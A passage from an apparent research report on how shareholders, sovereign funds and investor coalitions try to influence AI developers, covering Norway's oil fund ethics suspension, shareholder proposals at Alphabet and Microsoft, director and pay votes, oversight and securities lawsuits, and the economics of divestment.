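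The fund supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, mostly because there were fewer to vote on. Norges Bank Investment Management counted 316 such proposals on ballots in 2025, compared with 472 the year before. If the fund had supported the same share as in 2024, about a third, it would have backed 107. The smaller number of proposals therefore explains about 53 of the drop of 87. The other 34 reflect either weaker proposals, which is the fund's explanation, or the fund becoming more sceptical.

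### Why Norway suspended its ethical rules

Until November 2025, the fund also had formal guidelines, dating from 2004, for excluding companies on ethical grounds. An independent Council on Ethics could recommend excluding a company for its products or conduct, and Norges Bank's executive board made the final decision. The fund excluded Walmart early on for serious violations of human and labour rights. NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* (2025) credits the fund with prompting reforms at the company, after which the fund bought Walmart shares again in 2019.

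The war in Gaza brought the rules into conflict with the fund's largest holdings. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories, and the US government publicly expressed concern. The council planned to look at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet next. A UN special rapporteur had reported that all three gave Israel "virtually governmentwide access" to their cloud and AI technologies.

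Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that Caterpillar would become a "template". Bloomberg Law's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that up to $230 billion of technology shares were at stake. According to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*, the fund's holdings in the three companies under suspicion were worth $103 billion in mid-2025, so the larger figure must include other companies. Stoltenberg argued that selling the technology shares would undermine the fund's purpose as a broad, diversified investor and threaten the Norwegian welfare state.

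On November 4 parliament backed the government by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The governing Labour Party needed centre-right votes because its usual allies on the left were furious. Arild Hermstad, leader of the Greens, said the decision meant that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

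Stoltenberg claimed only that a forced sale was possible, and he was right, but he suspended the whole system to prevent something that was at least two decisions away. The council would have had to finish its review and recommend a sale, and Norges Bank could then have refused. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, was in a good position to know what it intended, and she said the decision to suspend the system "had no root in reality" because the technology holdings were never at risk (Bloomberg Law's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025)).

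Since 2006, ethical exclusions have reduced the return on the fund's share index by 2.42 percentage points in total, or 0.03 points a year, mostly because the fund could not own weapons makers. Exclusions for bad conduct, the kind the technology companies risked, raised returns slightly. These results are a poor guide to the cost of dropping Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, because the seven largest US technology companies make up more than 15 percent of the fund's shares.

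Under temporary guidelines, Norges Bank cannot exclude a company on ethical grounds or place one under formal observation, though it can reverse earlier decisions. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*, the council may only advise Norges Bank on which companies to talk to. The fund can still sell shares for financial reasons, and in 2025 it decided to sell or avoid 58 companies because of sustainability risks. But it must stay close to its index, so it is unlikely to drop one of the largest companies this way.

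### What may replace the rules

A government committee proposed a permanent replacement on October 15, 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the main changes. The council would still judge whether a company posed an unacceptable ethical risk, but would no longer recommend what action to take. Norges Bank would decide that, and would normally try to influence the company before excluding it. The fund would still publish its exclusions and the reasons for them.

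Most of the public argument has been about a different proposal, which would let the fund invest in some companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. One Green politician called it "completely crazy", according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026), while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it. The government will consult on the report before making its own proposal, so the permanent rules could still change.

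If the committee's plan goes ahead, an AI developer would have less reason to fear a sudden exclusion, because the body responsible for the fund's returns would also choose the penalty. A reasonable argument for this is that a fund gives up its votes when it sells its shares. However, persuasion can be slow. NYU Stern describes the fund's engagement with Walmart as lasting 15 years, and an AI developer could release dozens of models in that time.

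### The fund's exposure to AI shares

The ministry's choice of index largely determines how exposed the fund is to AI. The Norwegian government calculates that about 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on that index. In February 2026 the ministry asked Norges Bank whether the index had become too concentrated in a few companies.

Norges Bank replied on September 1 in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026). It agreed that concentration had risen, driven by the US market and hopes for AI, and that many of the largest companies now depended on the same things, including the return on AI infrastructure and the supply of advanced chips. The bank had tested how the fund would fare if AI disappointed investors. In the 2024 scenario, the fund lost 18 percent of its value. In a similar 2025 scenario, when the index was more concentrated,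 it lost 35 percent, or roughly $735 billion if the fund started at $2.1 trillion.

Even so, the bank advised against a cap on any country, sector or company. A cap could make the fund miss out on the companies with the best prospects, and in tests going back to 1994, lower caps on individual companies always produced lower returns. A cap on the technology sector would not cover companies in other sectors whose share prices also depend on AI. The bank concluded that the fund must accept the risk as a feature of an index that follows the market.

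That reasoning is sound for an investor that can't predict which companies will win, but it makes a quarter of Norway's state budget depend partly on the success of AI. The stress tests cover AI that earns too little but not AI that causes a catastrophe. An industry-wide pause might affect the fund much as disappointing earnings would, by lowering expected profits and share prices. The fund would have a strong financial reason to worry about such a pause. It probably wouldn't join a rush to sell, though, because its rules require it to keep about 70 percent of its money in shares, which means buying more after a large fall.

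### Other public and pension funds

Some much smaller funds have been more willing to start campaigns. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension led a 2024 proposal asking Meta to report on how well it prevented harm to human rights, and the asset managers Storebrand and Amundi joined it (Storebrand Asset Management's *Shareholder resolution at Meta AGM* (2024)). The proposal covered Meta's services in general, not only AI, and it failed. Another Danish pension company, PFA, helped file the audit committee proposal at Alphabet that Norway's fund opposed.

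New York City's pension funds have filed AI proposals, and one of them sued AT&T over an omitted proposal. Norway's fund has ample money for both tactics, but it prefers dialogue and voting. It says it may consider legal action where a company's conduct raises serious concerns about market integrity. It does not coordinate its votes with other investors.

State investors in the Gulf have a more direct relationship with AI developers because they help fund the technology. MGX, a state-backed investor in Abu Dhabi, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. The Qatar Investment Authority took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. These investors can negotiate privately before investing, when they have the most leverage, and could in principle ask for safety conditions. But Gulf governments also want to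 build AI industries at home, which gives them a reason beyond financial returns to keep development going.

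## Private dialogue and investor coalitions

Unlike the Gulf funds, most shareholders in AI developers bought their shares on the market and could not set terms. They can only ask the company to talk. A fund that owns a fraction of 1 percent of Alphabet may get no answer on its own, so many investors write in groups. These groups have had some success with technology companies in general, but the largest American developers have mostly ignored them.

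### From the first letter to a public dispute

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) gives the fullest account of how this works. In 2022 the alliance, a nonprofit that rates companies against the UN's development goals, set up a coalition of investors and civil society groups on ethical AI.

The coalition picks its targets from the 200 technology companies that the alliance rates on what they disclose. A small group of investors then writes to each target with questions and asks for a meeting. The letter usually goes to investor relations, the office that deals with shareholders. A helpful office brings in the staff who work on AI or human rights, but some offices answer everything themselves, and the investors never meet anyone who makes the decisions.

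At the meetings, investors compare the company with its competitors and ask for case studies and figures. Coalition members record the results on a shared platform and hold a call every quarter, partly to avoid repeating each other. Companies that get similar letters from several groups tend to cite "engagement fatigue".

Many investors track four milestones: they have raised the concern, and the company has acknowledged the problem, made a plan and carried it out. If progress stops, they can write to the board, publish the letter, file a shareholder proposal or vote against directors. The steps often overlap. Because proposals are due months before the annual meeting, an investor may have to file one while talks are still going well, then withdraw it if the company makes a good enough promise.

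### Why investors prefer to talk in private

Managers speak more freely in private and can change their minds without appearing to have lost, and the investor keeps its access to them. The coal suit and the SEC's guidance also gave large shareholders legal reasons for caution. The World Benchmarking Alliance advises investors to work in parallel with advocacy groups rather than join their campaigns, which could backfire while regulators are hostile to collective pressure.

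But outsiders can't check the results. An investor can take credit for a change the company had already planned, and a company can hold meetings for years to put off a proposal. The alliance reports that some companies privately confirmed that the coalition had prompted or sped up their AI principles, but it doesn't name the companies.

Private talks are also a poor way for investors to learn that a developer has paused work on a model. US disclosure rules generally stop a listed company from giving selected shareholders important unpublished information unless they agree to keep it confidential, and an investor who agreed could not trade on it. A delay to a major model would probably count as important. A developer could explain in a meeting how it decides whether to pause, but it could rarely reveal that it had just decided to do so.

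### Results of the coalition on ethical AI

The coalition has grown quickly. Fidelity International, Boston Common, Candriam and Amundi lead its investors, and 14 civil society groups also belong.

| | September 2022 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 32 | 64 |
| Assets they manage | $6.9 trillion | $11.3 trillion |
| Companies targeted | 44 | 81 |
| Main request | Publish principles for AI | Show who oversees AI, how the principles work in practice and how the company assesses effects on human rights |

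Within a year and a half, 19 of the original 44 companies had published their first AI principles. But the coalition began work two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many companies would have written principles anyway. The World Benchmarking Alliance found a clear correlation between being targeted and publishing principles, but it gives no comparison figure for similar companies that the coalition left alone.

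By late 2025, 52 of the 76 companies contacted by investors had responded, including those that did no more than acknowledge a letter. Only 31 of the 76, or about 41 percent, agreed to a meeting.

The big developers did worse than average, although Microsoft gave investors detailed answers and access to its chief responsible AI officer. Alphabet and Amazon are among the 52 companies that responded, but they sent only brief acknowledgements. Meta, Apple and Nvidia are listed as not having responded. Alibaba, Tencent and the chipmaker TSMC were more willing to talk.

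Founders' control may help explain the silence at Alphabet and Meta, but Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have no founder with a majority of the votes. A company worth trillions of dollars can probably ignore a letter from a group of small shareholders with very little consequence. The silence is not new. Open MIC complained in *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) that neither Amazon nor Alphabet had got in touch about any of the proposals it supported that year.

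### Policies and conduct

The coalition's best results are published documents. Among the 200 companies the alliance rates, the number with a committee or similar body for AI rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, and 71 had AI principles by September 2024. But the share of those principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60 to 53 percent. Among the platform companies that investors contacted, only Microsoft had published detailed findings from an assessment of its effects on human rights.

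A published policy is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Alphabet had AI principles both before and after it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, so a count of companies with principles would miss the change. Nintendo has no separate AI policy, but it avoids using new generative AI tools to design its games, which is more restraint than most companies with a policy have shown.

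The German software company SAP offers better evidence. By its own account, it requires an ethics assessment for every AI project, has carried out about 1,500 in recent years and rejects projects that fail. The number of rejected projects would be more informative than the number of assessments, though.

Shareholders have tried to get this kind of evidence from Amazon. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* reproduces a proposal for the company to compare its AI sales with its responsible AI policy, list any violations and explain what it had done about them. Amazon left the proposal off the 2026 ballot.

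### The other groups

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) mainly helps its members file proposals and publishes their arguments. It also started the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, which organises talks with technology companies. The alliance bases its requests on the Ranking Digital Rights Index, a comparison of how companies treat their users' privacy and freedom of expression. Access Now, a digital rights group, uses the same evidence to press the same companies but runs its own campaign.

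Open MIC, a small nonprofit, works mostly through shareholder proposals. In 2023 it helped file a proposal asking Amazon to disclose more about governments' requests to censor content, and the proposal won nearly 13 percent of independent votes. Open MIC noticed an unusually high number of abstentions on some proposals that year and suspected that companies had been lobbying other investors, but it offered no proof.

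PRI is much larger and asks for much less. It has thousands of members and runs a database where they can announce their votes in advance, but it endorses none of the proposals listed there. PRI gave its human rights award to the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition (PRI, 2025).

The groups' totals can't be added together because some investors belong to several groups. SHARE, Vancity, Parnassus, Mercy Investment Services and Zevin Asset Management all belong to the coalition on ethical AI. After Alphabet declined to talk to the coalition, all five filed or helped file proposals at the company in 2026, even though the coalition as a whole had not escalated.

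### The 2026 campaign over governments' use of Google's technology

Zevin's proposal on customer and user data asked Alphabet to report how gaps in its controls could let governments use Google's products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. Under the SEC's deadlines, Alphabet must have received it around the end of 2025.

The board opposed the report, saying that Alphabet already had a layered privacy framework and disclosed a great deal. In April 2026 Zevin sent the board a public letter asking for a meeting with management. Jessop of Reuters counted 42 organisations and 14 individuals among its signatories, with a combined $1.15 trillion under management. Neither Zevin's later SEC filing nor *Google’s business is now dependent on AI*, its ImpactAlpha article with Mercy, mentions a meeting taking place.

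The investors wanted to know what Google could see once a government had started using its technology, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) adds more precise questions about what would trigger a closer review of a contract, how a risky contract reaches the board, and whether directors see assessments of particular uses. One member of the group, Azzad Asset Management, also told Nolan that such contracts could make it harder for Alphabet to recruit talented staff.

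The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, and its affiliate JLens, an investment adviser, opposed the campaign and urged shareholders to vote against the proposal. ADL and JLens (2026) objected that the proposal named only one government contract, Project Nimbus, under which Google provides cloud services to Israel. They called this a double standard. They also argued that government customers need to trust that outsiders won't reopen a signed contract, and that Alphabet could lose business without that trust.

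They were right that the text names no other government contract. But the request applies to every government, and Zevin Asset Management also discussed the Pentagon, US immigration authorities and Saudi Arabia in its longer filing. The proposal's stated reason for singling out Nimbus was that Google had reportedly accepted terms limiting its power to restrict how Israel used the service. If that is true, Nimbus is a good test of whether Google can enforce its own rules. The commercial argument is more serious. A customer might well prefer a supplier that sets fewer conditions, so a developer that put strict conditions on its most capable models could also lose business.

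Norway's sovereign fund, which was not part of the group, announced shortly before the meeting that it would support the proposal. ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended voting against it.

The proposal lost on June 5 with 6.0 percent of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates support at 18.5 percent excluding all Class B shares and about 15 percent excluding only the founders' votes. The similar proposal at Microsoft six months earlier won 26.3 percent, but ISS had supported it and Microsoft had partly admitted a case of misuse.

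According to ADL and JLens, a substantially similar proposal at Alphabet won about 4.5 percent of the vote in 2025, so support may have grown slightly. However, if the two proposals count as the same subject under the SEC's rule, the 2026 proposal needed 15 percent to be eligible for resubmission, and Alphabet can exclude another one from its proxy statement until 2030.

### Assets managed and votes held

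The $1.15 trillion reported in the news covers everything the signatories manage, including bonds and other companies' shares. Their Alphabet shares were worth about $2.2 billion, or 0.05 percent of the company at a market value of $4.4 trillion. Nolan describes this stake as less than 1 percent, which makes it sound larger than it was.

The $2.2 billion stake looks small even for the signatories. Norway's fund had $18.1 billion of non-voting Alphabet shares at the end of 2025, besides its $30.5 billion of voting shares, according to HoldingsIntel's *Position history for NORGES BANK's holdings in ALPHABET INC*. The two holdings together made up about 2.3 percent of the fund. At the same proportion, the signatories would have owned about $27 billion of Alphabet. The gap may be because the $2.2 billion covers only the 34 investors who co-filed the proposal, as Zevin's filing says, and not everyone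 who signed the letter.

The table shows estimates of how many votes each side of this unofficial alliance could bring, assuming that all of the group's shares carried votes and that Norway's fund still had its holding from the end of 2025.

| | Zevin's group | Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Assets managed | $1.15 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Alphabet shares | $2.2 billion | $48.6 billion |
| Votes at Alphabet | 6 million | 98 million |
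| Share of all available votes | 0.04 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Share of the 744 million votes in favour | 0.8 percent | 13 percent |

On these figures, Norway's fund contributed roughly 16 times as many votes as the group that ran the campaign. Around 86 percent of the support came from other investors.

A company can infer from a large total of assets that many investors care about a subject. The total may also attract journalists, and through them other shareholders. But a company can look up what most large signatories own, and a manager that signs a letter has not promised to vote all its clients' shares the same way. Opponents' figures have similar limits. JLens says that its network represents $15 billion of Jewish communal capital, but this figure does not show how many Alphabet shares the network holds. A better summary of any such campaign would give the votes its members hold,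 the votes they have promised to cast, and the number of other investors who have publicly agreed to join them.

PRI's database lists only two members that declared in advance how they would vote on Zevin's proposal, one for and one against.

### Safety frameworks, pauses and outside testing

There is no public record of an investor coalition asking a developer when it would pause. Some coalitions have come close to raising outside testing.

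The coalition on ethical AI publishes the questions that its members used in 2024 and 2025. Members expect a company to show evidence of effective red teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences, and to use outside consultants if possible. They also want the body that governs AI to have a mandate to veto or change products. A committee with that power could stop a dangerous model, but the questions don't cover what would lead it to do so. Nor do they cover tests for the abilities that worry safety researchers most, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control.

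Investors also ask about risk management frameworks, but they mean general standards, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many developers have published more specific safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they would respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The coalition targets all five companies or their parents, but it does not mention any of these frameworks in its published questions.

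In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter to the US government, 1,171 employees of AI developers warned that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Investors who own shares in all the big developers could raise the same problem, within the limits of antitrust law.

SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that even the leading labs think the pace of AI progress may pose an existential risk to society. The group, which works with union pension funds, has filed proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking how much revenue the companies earn from AI and how much they need to justify their spending. Poor returns might persuade a board to build fewer data centres, but they might also persuade it to release products sooner to recover its costs.

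In October 2026, SOC Investment Group also urged three of the banks managing Anthropic's share offering to postpone it. Anthropic listed the following month. A delay might have held back some of the money for training new models, but the group says its objections are about operations and governance, not safety.

Investors may have held unreported meetings where they asked about pauses. Microsoft would be an easy company to start with because it has published a framework and already talks to the coalition. Members could ask which test results would make it hold back a model, who could overrule that decision, and whether anyone outside the company checks the tests.

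## Stronger tools than an advisory vote

Votes against directors, binding resolutions, lawsuits and share sales are harder for a company to ignore than a letter or an advisory vote. But several of these tools are easier to use against a developer that delays a model than against one that releases it too soon.

### Votes against directors

Most board elections have exactly as many candidates as seats. Under the older plurality rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed director can keep a seat with a single vote. Microsoft and most other large US companies now require a majority of the votes cast, which lets shareholders reject a director without nominating someone else. But at many companies, a defeated director only has to offer to resign, and the board may refuse.

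An investor can vote against a director at no extra cost and without anyone filing a proposal. Investors often vote against the chair of the committee responsible for the problem, which is harder when the whole board shares oversight of AI.

These votes rarely come close to removing anyone. At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, the least popular director, Hugh Johnston, won 91.5 percent and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, 93.5 percent. Microsoft's published counts show 1.34 billion votes for the report on customers' misuse of AI but only 438 million against Johnston, so at least two-thirds of the votes for the report must have come from shareholders who also backed him. To unseat him, opponents would have had to persuade holders of another 2.1 billion shares to switch sides.

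Proxy advisers could encourage more opposition. *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, an unsigned article on stateofai.pages.dev, reports that Glass Lewis's 2026 guidelines provide for votes against directors whose poor oversight of AI has caused material harm. Such a rule applies only after the harm has occurred, so it would do nothing about a dangerous model that had not yet caused any.

Investors would find it easier to make a case against a delay than against recklessness. Every shareholder can see a falling share price, but companies seldom publish the bad test results or near misses that investors would need as evidence of recklessness.

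### Votes on pay

Shareholders of US companies also hold advisory votes on executive pay. Pay could do more than board seats to encourage restraint, because executives usually decide when to release a model. A board could withhold part of a bonus if managers skipped a required test, or adjust sales targets so that a delay for safety reasons did not cost them money. In a rough precedent, Microsoft said in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in cybersecurity.

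The measure would have to be well chosen, because executives could meet a target for the number of safety tests and release the model regardless of the results. They also receive much of their pay in shares, so a delay that lowered the share price could easily cost them more than a safety bonus was worth.

The most prominent recent fight over pay was at Tesla, whose board is discussing a merger with SpaceX, the owner of xAI. In November 2025 shareholders approved a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, according to NBR's *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk’s $1.8tr pay package* (2025). To earn all of it, Musk must raise Tesla's market value above $8.5 trillion and meet ambitious sales targets for AI robots and self-driving cars. He gets no reward under these conditions for holding back a product that might be unsafe.

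Norway's sovereign fund opposed the package and said in November 2026 that it would again vote against Musk's pay. According to Nieuws.nl's *Noors staatsfonds verzet zich tegen megabeloning Musk bij Tesla* (2026), the fund wanted more transparency and a clear business reason for every benefit. Its objections did not concern the targets' possible effects on safety, and it supported Musk's re-election to the board.

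Tesla's accounts value Musk's pay award at about $158 billion, although he had not earned any of its 12 instalments by May 2026, according to IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026). On December 3, shareholders approved the pay in an advisory vote and re-elected Musk to the board, 金融界's *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026) reported. Tesla's directors serve three-year terms, so shareholders will not vote on his seat again until 2029.

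### Binding bylaws and rival candidates

In Delaware, shareholders can change a company's bylaws without the board's consent, and the company's charter cannot take that power away. But state law leaves management of the business to the board. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a proposed bylaw that would have made directors reimburse shareholders for the costs of election campaigns even when the directors' duties required them to refuse. The court accepted that bylaws could regulate how a board makes decisions.

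A bylaw forbidding the release of a certain kind of model would therefore probably be invalid. One requiring directors to see safety test results before a release would be more likely to be valid, and would be more useful to investors than another report. Texas law is less favorable to shareholders because it lets a company's founding document reserve the power over bylaws to the board.

Shareholders in both states can also nominate their own candidates for the board. Since 2022, SEC rules have required both sides' candidates to appear on the same voting card, so investors can pick some from each. The challenger must solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes, and a serious campaign at a large company costs millions of dollars. Many companies will list outside candidates on their own card, but usually only for investors that have held 3 percent of the shares for three years.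 That is $90 billion of stock at a $3 trillion company, and even Norway's fund, which holds 1.35 percent of Microsoft, would need partners to reach 3 percent there.

Founders hold enough votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX to make a contest for board seats pointless. A contest is more feasible at Microsoft and Amazon, but both have been very profitable for shareholders, and the index managers usually support the board. Microsoft's December 8 election is uncontested, with 11 candidates for 11 seats after one director withdrew, according to 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选* (2026).

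A hedge fund also has a stronger financial incentive to campaign against restraint than for it. Suppose a pause cuts the value of a $3 trillion company by 10 percent, and a fund then buys 0.1 percent of it for $2.7 billion. If the fund gets the pause reversed and the price recovers, it makes $300 million, easily enough to pay for the campaign. A fund that invested the same amount to bring about a pause would probably lose money on its shares, so it would need another motive, or large holdings elsewhere that the pause protected.

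### What each kind of lawsuit rewards

Shareholders who go to court usually bring one of two kinds of suit.

| | Oversight suit | Securities suit |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it compensates | The company | Investors who bought at an inflated price |
| What the shareholders must prove | Directors acted in bad faith | The company knowingly or recklessly misled investors, who lost money as a result |
| Conduct it rewards | Monitoring dangers and obeying the law | Accurate statements about products, costs and risks |
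| Main danger for a developer that pauses | Very little | Earlier promises of growth that it can't keep |

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware case, *Caremark*. Directors can be liable if they fail to set up a system for monitoring legal compliance and risk, or set one up and then fail to monitor it, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), the *Caremark* judge called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

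A 2019 ruling made it somewhat easier to get past the first stage. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused an outbreak that killed three people. The case went to trial in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, even though their testimony had made the judge question how the company tracked warnings.

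A ruling on Boeing in August 2026 is probably a better guide for AI developers, whose boards are likely to receive plenty of safety reports. After a panel blew off one of Boeing's planes in flight in January 2024, shareholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of warnings and approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. The court dismissed the suit. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), whose firm defended Boeing, explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the court saw the many reports to the board, and the company's responses, as possible signs that oversight was working. The court also took Boeing's adjustments and delays to its targets as support for the directors' good faith.

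The board of an AI developer could therefore probably study a worrying test result, approve the release anyway and escape liability if the model then caused harm. It would face a greater risk of liability if it ignored a clear warning of disaster or knowingly broke the law. The risk from breaking the law has become more relevant since California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that knowingly let managers disregard the framework would be tolerating a breach of the law, which courts treat much more severely than a bad business decision.

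Delaware law also protects a board that chooses to delay a release. In April 2026, a court upheld a board's decision to dismiss a very successful chief executive in *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*. According to Mondaq (2026), the court stressed that directors may act on credible risks before any harm occurs. The case concerned the company's leadership rather than its products, but the same reasoning should apply to a delayed release.

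Companies can also reincorporate in a state where shareholders are less able to sue. Texas lets listed companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3 percent of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf, and Meta has been considering leaving Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*.

### What shareholders won from Alphabet

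Alphabet's $500 million settlement over anticompetitive conduct is one of the largest ever in a suit brought on a company's behalf, according to The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on directors' liability. Two pension funds led the case. Alphabet, rather than the directors and executives the funds accused, appears to be paying for the settlement's reforms.

Alphabet promised to spend the $500 million in total over ten years, not on top of its existing spending, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025). In the same court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), Alphabet's lawyer says that one compliance programme cost $78 million in 2024, more than the settlement's average of $50 million a year. Judge Rita Lin compared the promise to guaranteeing her son a $15 allowance after giving him $20 for ten years. She concluded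 that Alphabet would probably have spent far more than $500 million on compliance anyway.

She also thought government investigations, not the shareholders' suit, had probably prompted most of the internal reforms. The new board committee on risk and compliance persuaded her. Lawyers on both sides described the committee as the hardest part of the negotiations, and Alphabet's lawyer believed the company would not have accepted it without the suit. The reforms must stay in place for at least four years, AppleInsider reported, and the court can enforce them. Lin later approved $37 million in legal fees, less than half of the $80 million the shareholders' lawyers wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

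Shareholders can evidently use a lawsuit to change how a founder-controlled board works, which no vote at Alphabet could have done. But they sued after governments had spent years collecting evidence of misconduct, and much of their case relied on that evidence. Shareholders worried about a dangerous model would probably not have such a record. The settlement also does not require the committee to do anything about AI safety, although Alphabet's lawyer said that much of the money could go towards compliance with European AI rules.

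### The suits against Microsoft

Securities suits are more common and potentially much bigger. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts 15 AI-related suits in those six months. They made up 13 percent of the main group of filings but 73 percent of the measured fall in market value ($385 billion of $529 billion).

Most of that probably came from one suit, which a pension fund for police officers and firefighters in St. Clair Shores, Michigan, filed against Microsoft in June over a drop in value. *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the drop at $357 billion. If Cornerstone Research counted all of it, this suit accounts for more than 90 percent of the AI total.

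Romero (2026), in *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI*, reports that the fund accuses Microsoft of hiding its Copilot assistant's technical problems and weak sales. In January 2026 the company disclosed that customers were paying for only 15 million Copilot seats, although more than 450 million people used its commercial office software. It also reported slower growth at Azure, its cloud business, and quarterly capital spending of $37.5 billion. Its shares fell 10 percent the next day.

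The suit also alleges that Microsoft concealed that catching up would require it to spend billions more and divert computing power from Azure to improve Copilot, according to Levi & Korsinsky's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed* (2026), a notice from a law firm looking for clients. A second suit alleges that Microsoft promoted its AI while breaking copyright law and falling behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

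If Microsoft had told investors early that Copilot was struggling, they would have had little to sue over. A developer that paused could likewise protect itself by promptly disclosing that the pause would hurt sales. It would be open to a lawsuit if it kept promising a launch date after managers had privately decided to miss it.

Investors could also bring a securities suit against a developer that exaggerated its caution. If a company said it never released a model before completing certain tests, then skipped them, shareholders could sue when the truth came out and the share price fell. This gives developers a reason to keep their safety promises, but also to make them vaguer. Possible damages grow with the price drop, so the further a pause would lower the share price, the more a company risks by having promised growth beforehand.

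### Why selling shares has little effect

An investor who sells shares on principle hopes to make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen tested this idea in *The Impact of Impact Investing* and found the effect too small to change companies' investment decisions. By their estimate, socially minded investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

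For every principled seller there is a buyer who only wants a good return. If a fraction φ of investors refuse to hold AI developers, the rest must hold more of those shares than they otherwise would, and they want compensation for the added risk. In a simple version of the standard model, the extra return they require is:

extra return = p × w × v × (1 − ρ²) × φ / (1 − φ)

Here p is the extra return investors expect from shares in general over safe assets, w is the developers' share of the stock market, v is the variance of their returns relative to the market's, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. A high correlation makes the effect smaller, because buyers can make room for the developers' shares by selling others with similar returns.

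Suppose p is 5 percent, developers make up a fifth of the market, their variance is twice the market's, and ρ is 0.8.

| Investors who refuse to own developers (percent) | Increase in the cost of capital (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.72 |
| 80 | 2.9 |

These assumptions give divestment a larger effect than Berk and van Binsbergen found, but the effect is still tiny at realistic levels of divestment. If the return investors require exceeds a company's long-run growth rate by four percentage points, a 2 percent boycott would lower its share price by about 0.4 percent.

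The model assumes that the remaining investors have plenty of money and no objection to owning more AI shares. That assumption is less likely to hold when a developer is trying to sell an enormous amount of new stock at once, so large funds might have more influence by refusing to buy than by selling shares they already own.

Selling shares punishes a company for restraint much more effectively than for conduct that ethical investors oppose. When an ethical investor sells, other investors still expect the same profits and will buy at a small discount. But a pause that lowers expected profits makes the company worth less to every investor. Microsoft's shares lost 10 percent in a day over disappointing results, about 25 times the effect of the 2 percent boycott.

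### When votes do more than sales

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare voting with selling shares in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). They model companies that can avoid harming others if they accept lower profits. If most investors care at least slightly about other people, voting, unlike selling, produces the best outcome for society. If most are purely selfish, selling does more good than voting, though usually still too little.

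Even a slight concern for others can lead a diversified investor to vote for preventing harm, because she bears almost none of the cost. Suppose a company can prevent $10 billion of harm by giving up $1 billion of profit, and an investor owns a billionth of its shares. If the company does this, she loses $1 and everyone else gains about $9 billion net. If she values other people's money at only a millionth of her own, that gain is worth $9,000 to her, so she votes yes. Her vote probably won't decide the result, but that reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit by the same proportion. If she sells her shares instead, she is certain to lose some diversification and barely moves the price.

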